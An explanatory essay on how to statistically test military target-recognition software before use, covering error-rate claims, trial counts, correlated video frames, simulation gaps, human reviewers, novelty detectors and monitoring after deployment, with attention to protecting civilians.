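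A testable claim names the place, season, sensor and target class. For example, it might state that in this valley from December to February, with this camera at 1,000 to 2,000 metres, version 7 of the software flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military lorries and correctly flags at least 80% of military lorries. The claim needs both rates, because software that flagged nothing would satisfy the first. The 1 in 1,000 limit is only an example, since the acceptable error rate is a matter of law and policy.

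Next, testers list the operating conditions. Four terrains (village, orchard, forest and bare slope), three kinds of weather (clear, fog and falling snow) and two light levels (day and night) make 24 combinations. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing obstacle detection for driverless trains, Wiesbrock (2026) says testers should keep dividing the conditions until the software is about equally likely to fail on any case within a category. Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible, but even a rough division is better than none.

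### Local data that developers haven't seen

The test needs recordings from the valley that include the civilian vehicles likely to be there: local pick-ups, buses, milk lorries and ambulances, and also vehicles that appear mainly in wartime, such as overloaded lorries carrying families away from the fighting. If farmers in the valley drive old army lorries, the recordings need to include those too, because they are the hardest cases.

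The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets sensible rules for such data. The independent test set must share no examples with the training data, stay hidden from developers, represent real operations, and include some unfamiliar cases. As issued, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model inside a targeting system.

In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (1997), Ratches, Walters and colleagues reviewed ten years of US Army research, during which the Army tested dozens of recognition systems. They explained that no theory could predict a system's performance, so testers needed withheld data that spanned the scenes the system would encounter.

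The test vehicles also have to differ from those in the training data, and testers should preferably film them on different days and roads.

A large test can also make a result look more certain than it is. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. Because the sample was so large, the calculated uncertainty was below 0.1%, and the researchers added more to allow for doubts about the quality of the data. How much to add is a judgement, but some should clearly be added when the test images may not resemble the place where the system will work.

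### The threshold, the pass mark and the number of attempts

Before the test, the army has to set the threshold, the number of attempts it will allow, and the result that counts as a pass. Testers who choose the threshold afterwards can pick one that happens to give a good result.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a system that falls just short of the required accuracy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A developer can improve the software after a failure, but the next attempt needs new test data, and the final report should list every attempt.

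Wood (2023) warns in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that if every failed test brings calls to cancel a weapon, developers will disclose fewer errors while making just as many. That is a good reason to treat early failures as normal, but they should still be reported.

### Results for each condition and group

An overall error rate depends on the mixture of test cases, as in the earlier snow example, so Wiesbrock wants test sets to match the frequencies expected in use. That gives a good estimate of the average but may leave only a handful of cases from rare conditions, and an opponent could exploit those conditions. Testers can avoid this by testing each condition thoroughly and then weighting the results by how often they expect it to occur. Anyone who expects a different mixture can redo the weighting.

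The same applies to groups of civilians. If old army lorries make up 1% of the valley's civilian vehicles, software that flagged one in ten of them and no other civilian vehicle would have an overall false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The farmers who drive those lorries would be unlikely to consider it safe. Wiesbrock argues that a system for detecting people on railway tracks should be required to meet its target for each skin colour separately, because excellent results for one group can hide poor results for another.

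### How many trials

Suppose the software has a probability p of flagging any civilian vehicle it examines. If the trials are independent, the chance that it examines n civilian vehicles and flags none is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 vehicles. So if the software examines 2,995 civilian vehicles and flags none, the army can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

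This is the smallest test that can support the claim, but it often fails good software. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate allowed, would fail it 78% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for a test that good systems usually pass. For that system to have about an 80% chance of passing, the test would need roughly 20,000 trials, with up to 12 errors allowed.

| True false alarm rate | Chance of passing: 2,995 trials, no errors | Chance of passing: 20,000 trials, at most 12 errors |
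|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | Almost 100% |

Testing all 24 combinations of terrain, weather and light separately takes at least 24 × 2,995 = 71,880 trials. A single error in any combination fails the test, so even software with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 in every combination, a hundred times better than required, would fail about half the time. Reporting results separately for five groups of civilian vehicles within each combination would raise the minimum to 359,400 trials, which is probably more than the number of vehicles in the valley.

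The detection half of the claim is easier to test. Finding 90 of 100 different military lorries in one combination of conditions is enough to support a detection rate above 80%. Most of the testing is needed to show that a rare error really is rare.

### Video frames are not independent trials

A few minutes of drone footage would not supply 2,995 independent trials, even though a drone filming a road records tens of thousands of frames in an hour. Successive frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle, so if the software handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too.

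Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames in a clip and r is the correlation between results within a clip. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 2,995 frames count as about 193 independent trials. If there are no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5%, or 15 times the claimed limit.

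Longer clips hardly help, because at this correlation a 30-frame clip counts as about 1.9 trials and no clip can count as more than two. The army would need about 1,550 30-frame clips of different vehicles to get the equivalent of 2,995 trials. Filming the same bus on ten mornings creates a similar correlation, so a test report should give the number of different vehicles as well as the number of images.

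### Fewer trials, more assumptions

Few armies could collect 71,880 independent trials for one valley. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in its 2024 annual report that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately evaluate software and AI of this complexity. Testers can reduce the number of trials they need in several ways, but each replaces some of the data with an assumption.

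In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of conditions so that each trial provides information about several factors. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001) criticised the usual practice of changing one factor at a time. Such a test might compare clear weather with fog, and open ground with forest, but never include fog in a forest. With three factors at two settings each, a full factorial design tests all eight combinations. A half fraction tests four, chosen so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together once.

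The smaller design assumes that most combined effects are small. Higdon recommends analysing the results with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. If fog and forest each triple the odds of a false alarm, a model without combined effects predicts that together they multiply the odds by nine, but the true figure could be 50. Higdon showed the benefits on simulated results, not in a field trial. Regression also needs some errors to work with, so it is better at finding the conditions in which software fails than at proving a very low error rate.

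Performance models predict results in untested conditions. Ross, McGinnis and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, write that these models take operating conditions as input and give the probabilities of what the recognition system will report. They say that many such models exist, but one rarely fits a particular need.

*Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)* (Ralph, Eaton and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with two target detectors. The researchers measured properties such as clutter and contrast in 80 infrared images, then fitted formulas relating them to each detector's results. For one detector, the formulas accounted for 72% to 80% of the variation in performance, and including each image's distance from the training data had greatly improved the fit. For the other, they accounted for only 23% to 50%. The two detectors had similar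 overall scores but failed on different images, so Ralph and colleagues thought a single model was unlikely to predict performance for all detectors. The percentages describe how well the formulas fit those 80 images, and predictions for a new valley would probably be worse.

Simulation can supply as many perfectly labeled trials as computing time allows, but testers have to assume that the software makes the same errors on real images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 50 networks trained on simulated radar images averaged 94.4% accuracy on simulated images and 78.9% on real ones of the same vehicle types. They averaged 53.9% on real images of two of those types taken at a steeper radar angle.

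The networks also ranked differently on real images. Of the four that the researchers examined closely, the one with the second-highest simulated score (98.4%) did worst on the real images (69.0%). Simulation is still useful for finding conditions worth testing in the field. Testers can also measure the gap between simulated and real results in some conditions and use it to estimate real performance in others, assuming the gap stays about the same.

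The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to pool the combinations. If testers treat all 24 as one, 2,995 trials are enough, or about 125 for each. But pooling can hide a high error rate in one combination. If the software flagged 2.4% of civilian vehicles in one combination and made no mistakes in the other 23, its average error rate would be only 0.1%. Pooling is reasonable for conditions with similar error rates, such as two kinds of bare slope. Testers would need evidence to treat a village and a bare slope as equivalent.

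### The software with its operators

If people check the software's flags, the test has to include those reviewers. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the AI model. The error that matters to an army is an approved attack on a civilian vehicle, which happens only when the software flags the vehicle and the reviewer accepts the flag.

It is difficult to measure directly how often reviewers catch false flags if the software produces few of them. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with 2,995 civilian vehicles would produce only about three. Testers could instead insert recordings of civilian vehicles that the software had wrongly flagged in earlier trials. If reviewers rejected 160 of 200 different recordings, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%.

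Testers would have to spread the inserted errors thinly over many normal shifts, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will look for them. The time limits, screens and other intelligence available to reviewers should also match real operations, so that the test measures how well they do their actual job.

### Unfamiliar inputs and refusal to classify

A novelty detector could also provide a safeguard for cases that the test didn't cover. It compares each new image with the training data, usually through the network's internal representations, and raises an alarm if the image is too different. The software can then refuse to classify the image and pass it to a person, or an autonomous weapon can break off its attack. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most such methods were designed for software that labels whole images,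 and that very few exist for software that also has to find the objects.

A novelty detector can miss most of a network's errors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tested four radar networks with a detector set to flag about 1% of images like the training data. Depending on the network, the detector failed to flag 44% to 77% of the real images that the network misidentified. It also flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images, although the networks identified at least 91% of those correctly, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

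*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports tests in which similar methods did little to prevent missed people. A standard detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. When three common novelty detectors screened out suspect images, the standard detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the rest. Screening with a monitor developed for the paper, trained on examples of the detector's failures, raised this to 84.5%.

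That is a large improvement, and learning from actual failures seems better than looking for anything unusual. But in images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor only raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor accepted.

Detection also depends on the type of unfamiliar object. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Most did significantly worse when the unfamiliar feature differed in colour from what the network had learned to examine. In software that classified reddish skin lesions, for example, one method detected red ink marks much better than black ones. If this carries over to targeting, an alarm might react to an unusual turret but overlook a white flag on the same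 vehicle. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would be easy to include in a trial.

A classifier's refusals also become less reliable as conditions change. The usual method is to refuse cases with low confidence scores, which works only if wrong answers score lower than right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that larger shifts in the data weakened this ordering, leaving classifiers "over-confidently wrong". Rescaling the scores improved calibration but not the refusals.

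If the software can refuse to classify a vehicle, the test has to report how often it did. If it refuses 40% of 2,995 civilian vehicles and flags none of the others, only 1,797 trials remain, which support an upper limit of about 1 in 600 on the error rate for the vehicles it classifies. It may also have refused all the difficult ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proposes a guarantee that covers both the error rate and the minimum share of cases answered, so software that refuses everything doesn't qualify. But the guarantee assumes that the same sensor data have the same right answer in the new place, which may not be true for irregular fighters.

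### Monitoring and repeat tests

Passing the test shows that the software worked in the conditions that testers recorded. During operations, the army can monitor whether the incoming data change, but *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that many methods for detecting a shift do not account for how much it harms performance. Monitoring the images would also miss a change in who drives the old army lorries, because the images would look the same.

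*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested monitoring against this less visible kind of change in civilian software. When the inputs looked the same but 2.5% of the right answers changed, monitoring detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. With a 5% change, new labels restored precision to about 91%, but only by roughly halving the share of cases the software answered. With a 10% change, the recalibrated software answered no cases, which is safe if a person can take over.

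A better check is to take a random sample of flags and establish what each flagged object or person really was. In the earlier example, with 500 fighters among 100,000 people and a detection rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a precision of 82%. If that rate doubled, precision would fall to 69%. Checking about 65 flags would give the army roughly an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false warning. This takes far fewer cases than the original test because the army checks only flags, which include all the false alarms.

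The investigations have to happen before any attack, and they need evidence beyond the image that produced the flag. Precision could also fall because fighters have left the area, even if the software works as well as before. Either way, a larger share of the people on the list are civilians, so the army should stop and find out why. The check wouldn't reveal missed targets. To find those, the army would need to investigate a sample of unflagged people or vehicles.

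A new software version, camera, season or district, or the arrival of refugees, should trigger a new test even without an alarm. Engineers may also compress a model to run on a drone's small computer, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression.

Retraining a network can greatly change its performance, even with the same data and design. The 50 radar networks in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* differed only in their random starting values, yet at the steeper angle the worst scored 10.5% and the best 95.6%. A test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, even if a retrained version has the same product name.

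*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that after conditions change, developers must update the stated operating conditions and the safety documents that depend on them. Otherwise the next commander will read a certificate that describes the valley as it was before the change.

### What the test cannot establish

No sample can include a tactic that the enemy hasn't invented yet. A team playing the enemy should try to fool the software, because that may expose weaknesses that ordinary recordings don't. But the results apply only to the tricks the team tried. Wood concludes that military testing is never really complete, since adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine a system.

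The test also can't establish a legal status that the sensor doesn't record. If testers know from other evidence which of the men they filmed were fighters, the test will correctly show that the software can't tell them from civilians who look the same. If they don't know, errors in their labels limit what they can prove. Suppose 1 in 200 of the men they labelled as civilians were really fighters. Software that identified everyone perfectly would then appear to have a false alarm rate of 1 in 200, and would almost certainly fail a test with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

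### Narrower claims

An army that can't test 24 combinations can ask for permission to use the software in fewer. If the army uses it only over bare slopes in clear weather, by day and by night, two combinations remain and the minimum falls from 71,880 trials to 5,990. Narrowing the target class also makes testing easier. A rocket launcher with its tubes raised has fewer civilian lookalikes than "a military vehicle", so testers can collect a larger share of them.

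Limits on area and duration also reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a weapon that searches two square kilometres for 20 minutes and examines ten civilian vehicles has about a 1% chance of flagging one, while a weapon that searches a district for a week and examines 10,000 would flag about ten. A short mission also leaves less time for fog to form or a convoy of refugees to arrive.

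These limits work only if something enforces them. A drone can check its position and the time fairly easily, although jamming can interfere with satellite navigation. Weather is harder to check. An instrument that measures visibility would be a more reliable way to trigger a stop in fog than a novelty detector, which might miss the fog. Commanders also have to accept that permission for a bare slope in January doesn't extend to the village below it, even when the enemy moves there.

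Even in a smaller area and on a shorter mission, a sensor still can't detect whether someone is an irregular fighter. The army can instead claim something a camera records, such as "this person is carrying a rifle" or "this group is firing a mortar". Testers can stage those scenes with actors, real weapons and farm tools, so they will know the right answer every time. With decision support, someone then has to find out who the man with the rifle is. An autonomous weapon can't leave that question to anyone, so the rifle claim would justify using it only where everyone carrying a rifle was a lawful target.
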